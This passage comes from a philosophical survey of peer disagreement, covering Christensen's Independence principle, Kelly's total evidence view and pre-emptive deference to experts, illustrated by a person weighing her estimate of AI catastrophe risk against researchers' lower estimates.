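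Elga's answer is right about what to believe, but Barnett's case of Ash and Jet suggests that a person who accepts it still has reason to think carefully, since Jet's inclination was irrational even though the two had the same credence. If 99 peers outvoted Ash, her credence should follow theirs, but she would still have judged the core evidence well or badly. So Nadia should take as much care over her 0.40 in a group of a hundred as she would alone, even though it will have much less influence on what she believes.

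### Calculators and trick questions

Independence seems to give the wrong result when the other person has obviously made a mistake. In Christensen's Careful Checking case, the first friend works out the bill on paper, checks it, redoes it several ways on a reliable calculator, and gets $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. Most people think she needn't lose much confidence in her answer. Yet her only reason to suspect her friend seems to be her own calculation.

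Christensen replies that she has another reason. Two people who had both done this checking would hardly ever sincerely announce different answers. If they do, one of them is probably joking, drunk, confused or not really checking. She can largely rule this out for herself, but not for her friend. This wouldn't help her much in Mental Math, where the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip, which she could have made without noticing. She could also have worked this out before seeing the bill, so her reasoning doesn't depend on $43 being right.

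Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving give a more difficult case. You are taking a multiple-choice maths test that sometimes includes decoys, which are wrong answers that seem right at first. You are about to choose C, but you notice that it counts a 2 twice, so you choose A. A friend who is just as good at these tests chooses C. You can surely conclude that your friend fell for the decoy, and the natural reason to give is the mathematical one that C counts the 2 twice.

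Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, says that you can instead rely on the fact that you *seem* to have spotted a decoy. When your friend has chosen an answer that seems to you to be a decoy, you are usually right. To test which reason matters, he changes the case. The test now contains as many double decoys (right answers that look like decoys) as ordinary decoys, and you and your friend have been right equally often in disagreements of this kind. Your mathematical reasoning is the same as before, but you can no longer dismiss your friend's answer. This strongly suggests that the mathematics was not what entitled you to dismiss it in the original case.

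Arsenault and Irving suggest that you may rely on your own reasoning when it explains how your friend went wrong. But in the version with double decoys, you would have the same explanation and it wouldn't help. Nadia may feel that she can see exactly where the researchers went wrong, but that should reassure her only if people in her position who feel this way are usually right.

Andrew Moon offers further counterexamples in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016). In one, which Christensen adapts under the name Reliable Source, Boris knows that Cho is reliable. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Boris then meets Quinn, about whom he knows nothing else, and Quinn denies that Peggy is there. Boris infers from Cho's two statements that Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is, so he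 ignores the denial. This seems reasonable, but his inference relies on the claim that Quinn disputes.

Moon revises Independence to allow exceptions for cases like this. Christensen thinks the principle may not need them, because Boris can describe his situation without assuming that Peggy is at the party. A source he knows to be reliable made a claim and said that a certain stranger would be unreliable if the claim was true. The stranger denied the claim. In most situations like this, the claim will be true.

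Christensen also worries that exceptions would permit too much. One of Moon's exceptions would let people use their own reasoning to criticise an opinion as badly supported, as long as they didn't do so by assuming that it was false. A forecaster could then say that the data make rain very likely, so an equally good colleague who predicts a dry day must have misread them. Independence is meant to prevent this kind of dismissal.

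### Citing one's evidence

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, objects to this whole way of defending the principle. Suppose you have moved into a flat where letters keep arriving for Adams, a former tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the post, believes that Adams still lives there, but you know that only you and your roommate do. Lord accepts that you could have an independent reason to discount Priscilla's opinion, such as having more evidence than she does. But he thinks it would be bizarre if you were allowed to cite the fact that you have more evidence but not the evidence itself.

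Christensen answers this, too, by changing the case. Two forecasters with equally good records study the same data, and only one of them predicts rain. Even if the data do support rain, that forecaster can't dismiss the other just by citing them. If citing your evidence were enough to dismiss Priscilla, it should be enough here. Christensen also explains why the whistle seems unfair. Once you have discounted Priscilla's opinion on independent grounds, you may use your evidence to support your belief and explain her mistake. The order matters, but people don't keep track of it in ordinary conversation.

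Lord also argues that conciliationists can't save their view by restricting the principle to disagreements between peers, even though that is all conciliationism needs. People can also be dogmatic towards those who are not their peers. Suppose a student disagrees with a professor about what a passage concludes, and decides the professor must be wrong because the student's own reading is right. A principle about peers doesn't explain what is wrong with this, so it loses much of the support that the broader principle had. Lord thinks the narrower principle is probably false as well. He concludes only that conciliationism can't be derived from a principle of this kind, not that it is false.

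Christensen agrees that Independence alone isn't enough to establish conciliationism, because it concerns how to assess the other person, not what to do with the assessment. But he has a reply to the example of the flat, so he has less need to narrow the principle than Lord supposes.

*More hope for conciliationism*, a recent defence, narrows the principle in a different way. It requires people to set aside only the reasoning that a disagreement puts in question. In the paper's example, a copy-editor called Rory regards her colleague Max as a peer on common historical knowledge until he tells her that the Black Death never happened. The revised principle is meant to let Rory keep using her overwhelming evidence that the plague happened. It may be hard, though, to say exactly which reasoning a disagreement puts in question.

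Christensen has a way of avoiding that problem. In his example, a doctor, Freny, uses one blood test to rule out two diseases, the first by simple reasoning and the second by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that affects only complicated statistical reasoning. Christensen has her set aside everything the test shows about either disease, and then ask how likely she was to judge each one correctly. She regains her confidence about the first disease but not about the second. Setting aside too much does no harm here, because she can still treat a conclusion she reached reliably like a reading from a reliable instrument.

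### Doing the sum again

"Reasoning" can refer to a particular episode of thinking or to any thinking of the same type. Brauer (2023), in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, argues that Independence is extremely weak if it concerns the episode and false if it concerns the type. If it concerns only the episode, the friend in the restaurant could set aside the sum she did five minutes ago, do it again, get $43 again, and use the new result to dismiss her friend's $45.

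Han van Wietmarschen had argued that a disagreement about a quick piece of reasoning casts doubt only on that particular attempt. Christensen replies with the example of a pilot flying so high that lack of oxygen has probably impaired her judgement. Before she reads any dials, she has reason to distrust *any* calculation she might make about her fuel. In cases like this, Independence has to cover more than one past episode. The same would apply to Nadia if she knew what the researchers thought before she started.

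This reply, which predates Brauer's article, doesn't rule out learning something by redoing a sum. If the friend gets $43 on five attempts, that is better evidence than getting it once. She can treat the five matching results as a fact about her reasoning, as in Careful Checking, without assuming that any of them is correct. So Independence can allow for the value of repeated reasoning. Repetition is weaker evidence for Nadia, because someone who rereads the same arguments is likely to make the same mistakes.

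### When too little is left

If someone disputes nearly everything you believe, Independence seems to leave you with nothing to judge them by. Christensen imagines meeting a man in a foil hat who says most people are deluded. The man says he saw Elvis's image in a waffle, and that Elvis told him only people with foil hats can think straight. Under Independence, you can't use the beliefs he rejects to show you are the sane one.

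Whether you have to take the man in the hat seriously depends on what else you accept besides Independence. One possible rule is that you must give way unless you have independent reason to think you are more likely to be right. Under that rule, the man should shake nearly all your beliefs. Christensen prefers a rule under which you give way only to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person is as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. You have very little such reason in this man's case, so he should hardly affect your beliefs. In his 2019 paper, Christensen adds that people are plausibly entitled to some trust in their own thinking by default.

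This avoids scepticism, but the man in the hat can follow the same rule. He has no independent reason to think that *you* are reliable, so he needn't listen to you either. The rule protects any set of beliefs that differs enough from everyone else's, whether or not those beliefs are sane.

Less extreme disagreements can themselves be evidence of who is unreliable. Christensen imagines that you own an almanac that you know is 98% accurate. Of other people's almanacs, 99% are just as accurate, but the remaining 1% are right only 1% of the time. You look up the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a stranger's almanac disagrees. If almanacs make their mistakes independently, your confidence in the answer should fall from 0.98 to 0.60. But if the stranger's almanac also disagrees about a second, unrelated question, it is probably one of the bad ones, and your confidence in the first answer should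 rise back to 0.93. After 17 disagreements in a row, as in Christensen's example, you could be practically certain. This works only because you knew from the start that your own almanac was good. Nadia would need a similar assurance about herself before she could treat the researchers' repeated disagreement as a sign that they are unreliable.

Many disagreements are about whole clusters of connected questions. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she can still count Beth's other supposed mistakes against her. If she sets aside her reasoning about the whole cluster, Elga thinks, she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's reliability on such matters. Either way, the equal weight view doesn't require her to give way. Elga also uses this to make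 the problem of self-trust less serious, since you will regard fewer people as peers on a controversial question than you might expect, and those people will often agree with you.

Christensen is not so sure about Ann. She may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which gives her some independent reason to listen. He thinks the pressure to give way should weaken gradually as the disagreement widens. This is more plausible than Ann suddenly ceasing to have any opinion about Beth. It also fits Nadia's case. She may disagree with the researchers about how quickly AI will improve and how careful companies will be, but she still has plenty of independent reason to respect them.

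In other cases a person has enough information but can't trust their own judgement of it. Christensen describes Isaac, who loathes his president and thinks him a habitual liar. Isaac realises his loathing may have distorted this opinion. But it may also distort his assessment of his own reliability, and make him too quick to conclude that the people who disagree with him are racists or have fallen for propaganda. Christensen thinks this should lower Isaac's confidence further, but doesn't know how to say by how much, or where the self-doubt would end. Similarly, if Nadia is afraid of AI, her fear may have raised her estimate to 0.40, and may also make the calmer researchers look complacent to her. She can set aside her reasoning about AI when she judges them, but her fear may still affect that judgement.

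## Kelly's total evidence view, and the case of experts

Nadia and the researchers have all judged the same arguments. If she reaches 0.15 by averaging six estimates, what those arguments support makes no further difference. Thomas Kelly thinks this can't be right. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, which first appeared in a longer version in 2010, he attacks the equal weight view with a series of cases.

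In Kelly's Case 4, two peers have the same substantial evidence about a hypothesis, and it supports a credence of 0.2. Christensen, who replies to Kelly, calls them Right and Wrong. Right sees how weak the case for the hypothesis is and gives it 0.2. Wrong badly overestimates the evidence and gives it 0.8. When they compare notes, the equal weight view requires both to move to 0.5.

Kelly agrees that Wrong should become much less confident, since he should have been less confident all along, and that Right should become somewhat more confident. But Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far. On the equal weight view, both should still have moved to 0.5 even if the evidence had supported 0.8 or 0.6.

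In Kelly's Case 5, both peers misjudge their evidence. It supports a credence of 0.3 in the hypothesis, but one peer has 0.7 and the other 0.9, so they split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both, and anything lower is unreasonable. Kelly, who credits this objection to Aaron Bronfman, doubts that two people can make a misjudgement reasonable just by meeting someone who has made a similar one.

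A defender of the equal weight view might say that a reasonable belief requires both splitting the difference and having judged the original evidence correctly. Kelly replies that Right's 0.5 credence in Case 4 would then be reasonable and Wrong's would not, although the two now have the same evidence and credence.

He also compares a disagreement between two people with a conflict among one person's own beliefs. Someone who notices that two of their beliefs are inconsistent can keep the one with better support rather than give up both. *More hope for conciliationism* replies to a similar comparison that Kelly made later. A peer's disagreement is more like working through a question twice, on comparable evidence, and getting a different answer each time. It would then be strange to throw out the second answer simply because it conflicts with the first.

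Cases 4 and 5 assume that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence, which philosophers call the uniqueness thesis. Kelly thinks the thesis is false and grants it only for the sake of argument. Without it, one peer at 0.7 and another slightly lower could both be reasonable, and could both know this, so he sees no reason for either to revise their credence. Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, answers that two different credences can be equally rational but not equally accurate, because one will be closer to the truth. If you have no reason to think your credence is the closer one, you have a reason to revise it. Cohen's answer seems right for Nadia, who would learn little from hearing that 0.40 was a reasonable estimate if 0.10 was reasonable too.

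### Litmus paper

Kelly also asks why other people's opinions are evidence at all. If it rains on 80% of the days when a forecaster predicts rain, her prediction is evidence of rain because the two tend to occur together. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of an acid for the same reason. An opinion is therefore one more fact about the world, and it seems arbitrary to let opinions settle a question while ignoring the facts they are based on.

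A conciliationist could reply that an opinion and the evidence behind it should not be counted separately. Suppose you are colour-blind and ask two assistants what colour the litmus paper has turned. One says red and the other says blue. The paper is one colour or the other, but you can't count its colour as a third report. Nadia is in a similar position, because she can find out what the arguments support only by judging them, and she has already counted that judgement as her 0.40.

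### The proof that nobody accepts

Kelly used to be more steadfast. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly argued that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement does not by itself make it less rational to keep your belief. Someone persuaded by Case 4 might still be tempted by a version of this view, on which whoever judged the evidence correctly may ignore the other person.

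Case 6 shows why he gave that up. A mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, she recognizes that it is, and she becomes practically certain that the conjecture is true. She then shows the proof to a colleague, who studies it carefully and declares it unsound. Three more colleagues independently reach the same verdict, and eventually the whole profession rejects the proof.

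It would be unreasonable for the expert to remain practically certain, even though she is right. Her colleagues' verdicts are misleading evidence, but she still has to take them into account. And if all the verdicts together should lower her confidence, the first should lower it a little. Otherwise she could consult the entire profession, one colleague at a time, and remain as certain as when she started.

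Kelly explains this by saying that people who judge well are usually somewhat aware that they do, but can't be certain. Someone who gives a peer's opinion no weight is treating it as certain that the peer made the mistake. He compares the mathematician to someone who makes a flawless plan while drunk and should trust it less because they were drunk. But a drunk person's decisions can still be better or worse, depending a great deal on the reasons for them. Similarly, the proof still supports the conjecture after a colleague has rejected it.

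On the *total evidence view*, what it is reasonable to believe after a disagreement depends on both the first-order evidence and the higher-order evidence that people's opinions provide.

### When opinions swamp the evidence

In Case 4, the two peers' opinions are opposed and equally strong. Kelly thinks the reasonable credence for both peers is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. On his view, the opinions don't cancel out and leave it at 0.2, because evenly divided opinion is itself a reason to be undecided and is now part of the total evidence.

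He gives no formula, and he denies that there is any general answer to which kind of evidence counts for more. But a crude formula can illustrate the idea. Suppose the first-order evidence counts for as much as two people's opinions. In Case 4 the answer would be

(2 × 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.35,

and in Case 5 it would be

(2 × 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.55.

If there were a hundred peers, divided evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the answer to Case 4 would rise to about 0.49. If a hundred peers averaged 0.8 on evidence that supported only 0.3, the answer to Case 5 would be about 0.79. With this many peers, what the evidence supports hardly affects the answer, so the total evidence view gives almost the same result as the equal weight view.

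Kelly accepts that if enough generally reliable people independently commit the same fallacy, it becomes reasonable for them to believe its conclusion once they compare notes, even if there is no good argument for it. This makes Case 5 a little less damaging to the equal weight view, because if a hundred people can make a misjudgement reasonable by agreeing on it, two people can presumably make it slightly more reasonable.

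However, the hundred people need to have reached their views independently. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who trained at Oxford. Nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation believed in an important distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which don't. Most of those who studied at Harvard rejected the distinction. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. He thought students at each place had found one set of reasons especially persuasive because they heard it from teachers they knew and admired.

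Kelly concludes that G. A. Cohen should sharply discount the number of philosophers on each side, because someone who already knows what a teacher believes learns nothing more from hearing that a student who follows the teacher believes it too. This is true even if the student is reliable. A student with a good teacher may be right more often by copying than by thinking alone. Similarly, the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

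If Nadia found out that all five researchers had taken their 0.10 from the same supervisor, she should count them as closer to one person than five. Averaging her estimate with a single 0.10 would give her 0.25 instead of 0.15. Hartry Field pointed out to Kelly that the same can apply to people who haven't influenced each other. If Nadia knew that two researchers would always react to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement would count as one piece of evidence.

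### A share larger than the bill

First-order evidence can also swamp opinion. Suppose the two friends in the restaurant are working out their shares again. One correctly gets $43, but the other announces $450, more than the whole bill. Nearly everyone agrees that the first friend can dismiss this answer, however good her friend's record. On Kelly's view, she can do so because she knows the total on the bill, which makes a share of $450 impossible.

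Conciliationists have to explain this without letting her rely on her own calculation. Elga's version of the equal weight view depends on what she would have expected beforehand. Before dinner, she would hardly have thought the two friends equally likely to be right if one named a share that struck the other as absurd. Christensen treats this like the calculator case, in which such a strange disagreement suggests that her friend is joking, drunk or confused.

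Kelly's explanation is the most natural of the three, but it may leave something out. Suppose the diner has taken a drug that makes people misread bills, so that they find correct answers absurd as often as wrong ones. The total on the bill is the same, but she can no longer dismiss her friend so easily. Kelly can answer that the drug is higher-order evidence, which his view also takes into account. The case of the $450 share therefore doesn't show which view is right.

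The horse race makes the equal weight view look obvious, but it does not favour that view over Kelly's total evidence view. Kelly points out that each spectator starts with different evidence, namely how the finish looked from where they stood. When they share their impressions, each gains a second one that contradicts the first and is just as good. Their total evidence then favours neither horse, so the total evidence view also requires them to suspend judgement.

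### What Right and Wrong should believe

Christensen agrees with Kelly that Wrong's 0.5 is not fully rational, and that two people who have both misread their evidence don't become rational by splitting the difference. But he denies that conciliationism implies otherwise, because it concerns the correct response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. Someone who handles the rest of the evidence badly and then responds correctly to this one piece is unlikely to end up with a rational belief.

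Wrong also had another reason to revise, because the original evidence supported 0.2 all along and he should have paid attention to it whether or not he met Right. The disagreement gives them equally strong reasons to move, but Wrong should move further because he has this additional reason.

This leaves Kelly's puzzle about how two people can have the same evidence and the same credence without being equally rational. Christensen answers that the same evidence can bear differently on different people. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, with a 50% chance that his pill contains the drug. This gives him a good reason to doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but gives nobody else a reason to doubt theirs. Similarly, Wrong's opinion is a check on Right's reasoning in a way that Right's own opinion can't be.

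If so, the two opinions are not evenly balanced from Right's point of view. Her only new information is that a peer reached 0.8, and she should move all the way to 0.5. Christensen accepts Kelly's claim that a third person who knew the evidence and both opinions should end up below 0.5.

He adds an example to show that balanced evidence can remove all support for a conclusion. Jocko sees a painting in a museum that looks like a plain red rectangle. On the way out he reads a sign explaining that half the canvases in the show are red and the other half are white but lit to look red. The painting's appearance favours red and the sign favours neither colour, yet Jocko's credence that the painting is red should be only 0.5, because the sign has removed his reason to trust how it looks.

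Stewart Cohen, who also defends the equal weight view, thinks Christensen's defence concedes too much. The view is incomplete if it doesn't specify what credence Wrong should end up with, whereas on Kelly's view he should adopt whatever credence his total evidence supports. Cohen also works out the strange consequence that if Right and Wrong both respond rationally, Wrong apparently ends up closer to what the original evidence supports, even though he began with a mistake. Right should move to 0.5, because her only new evidence is misleading, while Wrong should apparently move to 0.2, because his original evidence and Right's opinion both support it.

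### Weighing a proof against a person

Christensen also objects to Kelly's idea of weighing everything together. Suppose the friends agree that the bill is $71.20, and that each owes half of it after a 20% tip, rounded up to the next dollar. These figures make $43 certain and $45 impossible. If the first friend gave them full weight, her friend's answer of $45 would make no difference, because people's reliability cannot change the result of a sum. Yet nearly everybody agrees that she should become less confident, so she must be setting the arithmetic at least partly aside.

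The same objection applies to the mathematician in Case 6, whose proof makes the conjecture certain. The crude formula above avoids the problem only because it gives the evidence the weight of two people, however conclusive the evidence is. This partly sets the evidence aside, and nothing in Kelly's view determines that the right number is two.

Whiting describes a related difficulty in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*. A detective's clues suggest that the butler is innocent, but an assistant says it would be irrational to believe this. The assistant hasn't suggested that the butler is guilty, and might add that believing him guilty would be irrational too. It is hard to see how such a remark could outweigh the clues the way a bloody glove would.

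### Whether anyone can follow the view

Nadia would have trouble applying the total evidence view to herself. Using the crude formula again, suppose the arguments about AI count for as much as two people. If they really support 0.40, her credence should be

(2 × 0.40 + 0.40 + 5 × 0.10) / 8 ≈ 0.21.

If the arguments really support 0.10, Nadia should settle on about 0.14. But she judges that they support 0.40 in either case, so if she has misread them, she will follow the same instructions just as carefully and settle on 0.21.

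Kelly admits that good and bad judgement can feel the same from the inside. He imagines a seminar in which you at first regard a classmate as your peer. As the term goes on, you disagree often, his arguments seem flimsy to you, and you decide that he isn't your peer. Elga's bootstrapping argument would rule this out, since you have no independent evidence against him. Kelly thinks it can be reasonable if the classmate's arguments really are flimsy and you haven't just become too dogmatic to appreciate them. He insists that this difference matters even though you may find it hard to tell which is the case.

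Stewart Cohen uses this difficulty to argue against Kelly. How far Right should move depends only on what her evidence supports. After the meeting, her evidence doesn't show that Wrong is the one who misjudged. If it did, she could ignore him, and Kelly agrees that she can't. So having judged better than Wrong can't entitle Right to move less than halfway.

Kelly answers that people can sometimes recognise directly what their evidence supports, without further evidence about their own reliability. Cohen objects that you recognise something only if you know it, and Right no longer knows that her credence is the correct one once Wrong has disagreed with her. Kelly might reply that Right could lose this knowledge and still have better reason to trust her judgement than Wrong has to trust his. But Cohen thinks this wouldn't help Right either. You may have better reason to trust your thermometer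 than your neighbour has to trust hers, and still have no reason to think yours is the better one, because you may know nothing about how hers works.

These arguments show that Kelly's view gives little practical guidance, but it may still be correct about which beliefs are reasonable. The advice to believe what the evidence supports doesn't help people who misread the evidence, but misreading it is still a mistake. Christensen's final version of Independence is no easier for Nadia to apply. In practice she needs a procedure she can carry out, such as averaging or asking how reliable people like her usually are. Someone who understood the arguments better could then use Kelly's standard to criticise the result.

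On Kelly's view, an impression that fits the evidence should have more influence than one that doesn't, whoever holds it. If the arguments support 0.40, the researchers should raise their estimate, and Nadia should not lower hers all the way to theirs. If the arguments support 0.10, her 0.40 is a mistaken opinion and deserves no extra weight for being hers. Kelly agrees with Elga that it would be absurd to let everyone favour their own judgement, because two friends could then each treat the same disagreements as proof of being the better judge.

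This also changes the verdict on Ash and Jet. Barnett has both move to ½, but Kelly's view implies that both should lean towards *q* because Ash's reasoning was flawless, although Jet won't know why.

### Replacing one's reasons

Nadia would face a different question if the researchers were clearly better judges than she is. Linda Zagzebski thinks that when you recognise someone as an authority on a question, the fact that they believe something replaces your own reasons rather than adding to them. She adapts this idea, called *pre-emption*, from Joseph Raz's account of authority in general. Arnon Keren has defended it too, as have Constantin and Grundmann. Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger think instead that an expert's opinion is evidence to weigh with the rest of your evidence. Philosophers also call this a total evidence view, though Kelly's view is about peers rather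 than experts.

The main argument for pre-emption compares track records. Suppose an authority answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, you do so 60% of the time, and your mistakes are independent of the authority's. You will disagree on 42 questions in every hundred, and the authority will be right about 36 of them. If you overrule the authority in a quarter of these disagreements, with no insight into which quarter to pick, you will be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 90% if you never overrule it.

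Lackey suggests that you could do better by deferring except when you are certain that the authority is wrong. This would work if your certainty were a reliable sign of the authority's mistakes, but then you would be the better judge of those questions and should not have been deferring on them. Keren defends pre-emption but also doubts this argument for it, because you could make fewer mistakes than the authority by sometimes suspending judgement when you disagree. If you suspended judgement whenever you disagreed, you would make four mistakes in a hundred instead of ten, but you would also give up 36 correct answers.

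The argument is less convincing if you want a probability rather than a yes or no. As with Huemer's two measuring devices, the less reliable judge can still affect how confident you should be, provided that the two judges' mistakes are independent. But if the authority has already taken your reasons into account, adding them again would count them twice.

You may also know something that the authority doesn't. Imagine an amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed. He shouldn't just adopt the chief inspector's opinion, but he may be no good at working out what the clue means. Elga describes treating an advisor as a *guru*, which roughly means believing what you expect the advisor would believe if she had your extra evidence. If the amateur can't predict what the inspector would make of the clue, he should show it to her.

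### Four thousand pills

Critics of pre-emption often use the example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Lackey argues that if the doctor's opinion has replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient has no way to see that the advice is crazy.

Zagzebski replies that the patient can be more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is reliable. The patient might be 0.99 confident in the doctor but 0.999999 confident that 4,000 pills an hour is too many. The patient could then reasonably stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question. Constantin and Grundmann point out that the patient keeps their own reasons under pre-emption, but shouldn't count them towards the conclusion while the doctor is an authority.

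*Preemptive Authority* defends pre-emption against this kind of example by proposing that laypeople can reject some outrageous expert judgements but not all of them. Seeming outrageous is not enough reason to reject a judgement, since some outrageous judgements are true. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, thinks Lackey's objection is stronger against a single expert than against a consensus. It is hard to imagine nearly all genuine experts recommending something absurd, and if they did, it might be right to believe them, since science has often turned out to be very counterintuitive.

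Experts can also be dangerous without seeming absurd. Lackey makes this point in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, which concerns experts who exploit the people who trust them. Someone who has stopped relying on their own reasons may be slow to notice the exploitation.

The reply about the pills is a partial concession to Lackey, because if the patient's own reasons can determine whether the doctor still counts as an authority, they affect what the patient ends up believing, though less directly. Uncertainty about who is an authority has a similar effect. Suppose Nadia would adopt 0.10 if she were sure that the researchers were better judges, and would keep 0.40 if she were sure that they weren't. If she is 80% sure that they are, a natural compromise is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. This is close to the 0.15 she actually holds, and she could reach it without treating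 the researchers as peers.

The distinction between peers and authorities may matter less than it seems. Thomas Grundmann argues in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* that pre-emption also handles disagreement between peers better than the equal weight view or Kelly's.

### The novice's impression

Suppose Omar spends an afternoon reading the arguments about AI and forms an independent impression of 0.70. If he recognises the researchers as authorities, pre-emption requires him to have a credence of 0.10, just as it would if his impression were 0.02. He still has the impression and can tell people about it, but it has no effect on what he should believe. On Lackey's view it may have some effect, though perhaps a very small one. If Omar gave it 1% of the weight, his credence would be 0.106.

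Worsnip suggests a practical reason to prefer pre-emption here. An ideal thinker might give their own assessment the small weight it deserves, but real people tend to be overconfident. If Omar tried to give his impression a little weight but actually gave it 30%, he would end up at 0.28. He might do better to give it none, since he would lose very little by ignoring it.

Worsnip also distinguishes people who are less competent than the experts from people who aren't competent at all. Someone without technical training makes a mistake if they try to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet, even if they get the right answer. They can leave the data alone without irrationally ignoring evidence, because nobody has to draw conclusions from evidence they can't assess. If the arguments about AI are beyond Omar in this way, his 0.70 is probably stronger evidence about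 him than about AI.

Jäger objects to pre-emption mainly because it neglects understanding, which he considers one of our main aims as thinkers. That aim gives Omar a good reason to keep reading and form his own impression. But he can still believe 0.10 in the meantime, just as Barnett's students can work on a problem themselves while believing the textbook's answer.

Omar also has to decide who the experts are. Worsnip points out that people with the public status of experts are easy to find, but some of them are unreliable. Finding out who is reliable is much harder, because checking someone's past answers usually requires another way of knowing the right answers. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, so Omar would have to judge the researchers by how well they have answered other questions.

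People can also be experts on one question but not on another that sounds similar. An epidemiologist may know how a virus spreads without special insight into how to balance the risk of infection against the harm of keeping children out of school. Nadia's estimate combines judgements about what companies will build and whether their precautions will fail. If the researchers are authorities only on the first, she could adopt their 0.3 for it, keep her own 0.5 for the second, and arrive at 0.15 again.

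## Whether an impression is evidence, for its owner and for others

Suppose Nadia finishes her year of study before she knows what anybody else thinks, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.40. She now knows that a careful person who spent a year on the arguments reached that estimate. If that person were a stranger, Nadia would treat this as evidence, and it isn't obvious why she should ignore it because the person is herself.

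In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly uses a case like this against the equal weight view. Someone considers the evidence for a hypothesis and arrives at a probability of 0.7. The fact that they arrived at 0.7 is then a new piece of evidence. Next they hear that a peer arrived at 0.3, and the equal weight view requires them to move to 0.5, whatever the original evidence supports. When a third peer reports, the answer depends on three opinions, and so on. Kelly sees no principled reason why opinions should settle the matter when there are two or more of them but not when there is only one. But if a single opinion settles it, people who know only their own opinion can never be irrational, because whatever probability they arrive at, whether 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, is the one they ought to hold.

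Kelly thinks the trouble arises because the equal weight view credits people for being good judges in general and ignores how well they judged in the particular case. If general competence is enough when two people compare opinions, it should also be enough when one person judges alone. Nadia's 0.40 would then be reasonable even if she had misread half the papers.

Christensen gives a reason to treat one's own opinion differently. Suppose he does a calculation in his head and gets 43. Reflecting that he got 43 shouldn't make him more confident. But if a reliable friend also gets 43, he should become more confident, and if she gets 45, less. Her answer is useful because it is a check on whether he made a mistake, which his own answer can't be. So when Nadia is alone, the fact that she reached 0.40 adds nothing to the arguments, and 0.40 is reasonable only if the arguments support it. Kelly's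 argument requires one opinion to work in the same way as two, and Christensen has explained why one opinion doesn't.

### A fact that matters to one person

Christensen's drug trial, in which his pill may ruin his algebra without his noticing, makes it easier to accept that the same fact could be evidence for one person and not for another. He felt no effect in earlier trials, but he has watched recordings of himself insisting on obviously wrong answers. When somebody gives him an algebra problem today, he should be far less confident of his answer than usual.

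Suppose a stranger reads the same problem, together with a note that "DC had a 50% chance of taking an active pill". The stranger has the same two pieces of information as Christensen, but can ignore the note because it is about someone else. If Christensen forgot his own name, the note should worry him only to the extent that he suspected it was about him.

The fact that Nadia reached 0.40 also has different weight as evidence for Omar and for Nadia. Omar can compare it with his own reading of the arguments, or use it in place of one if he hasn't read them, but Nadia has no separate reading to compare it with.

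Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, argues that one's own opinions can be evidence after all. If Cr(*p*) is a person's credence in *p*, the claim that their opinion is inert amounts to

Cr(*p* given that my credence in *p* is *r*) = Cr(*p*).

Finding out how confident you are should sometimes change how confident you are. Let *p* be the claim that you have a credence of 0.8 in something, and suppose you are 0.9 confident of *p*. If you learned that your credence in *p* was in fact 0.8, you would become certain of *p*, because *p* itself would be something in which you have a credence of 0.8. Your confidence should also change if you have good reason to believe that neuroscientists have arranged for you to be confident only of truths.

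These cases are too strange to matter much to Nadia, but Lasonen-Aarnio's argument also rests on the ordinary observation that people don't always know exactly what they think. If a Frenchwoman is shouting at you and your French is rusty, it helps to ask bystanders what she said. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it can also help to ask yourself what you make of it, though most people assume it can't, and that it is at best implausible to treat other people's present opinions as evidence but not your own.

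This need not conflict with what Christensen says about 43, since he already knows that he got 43 and learns nothing by reflecting on it. Nadia could be in a different position. Suppose she would have guessed that her estimate was 0.40, but she keeps turning down bets that would be good at that number and concludes that her estimate must be nearer to 0.30. She may have learned something about how the arguments as a whole strike her, including considerations she couldn't list. But if she notices her 0.30 again tomorrow, she will learn nothing new, so she can't use it to keep lowering her estimate.

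An old opinion can also be evidence, and even people who think present opinions are not evidence for the person who holds them may accept this. Suppose Nadia finds a five-year-old notebook in which she considered the same arguments and put the probability at 0.20, and she has forgotten how she reached that number. Her younger self is then rather like another person who has read the arguments, but one especially likely to have made the mistakes Nadia still makes.

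### People as thermometers

The equal weight view gets some of its appeal from a comparison with instruments. Kelly describes a case in which you and a neighbour have thermometers that have been equally reliable. Yours reads 68 degrees and your neighbour's reads 72. It would be silly to keep believing that it is 68 just because that thermometer is yours.

White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own opinions as a third party would, like thermometer readings. If they should, it seems that they can't reasonably trust their own convictions over someone else's unless they already had reason to think they were more likely to be right. White uses probability to suggest that this predicament may not be as bad as it seems.

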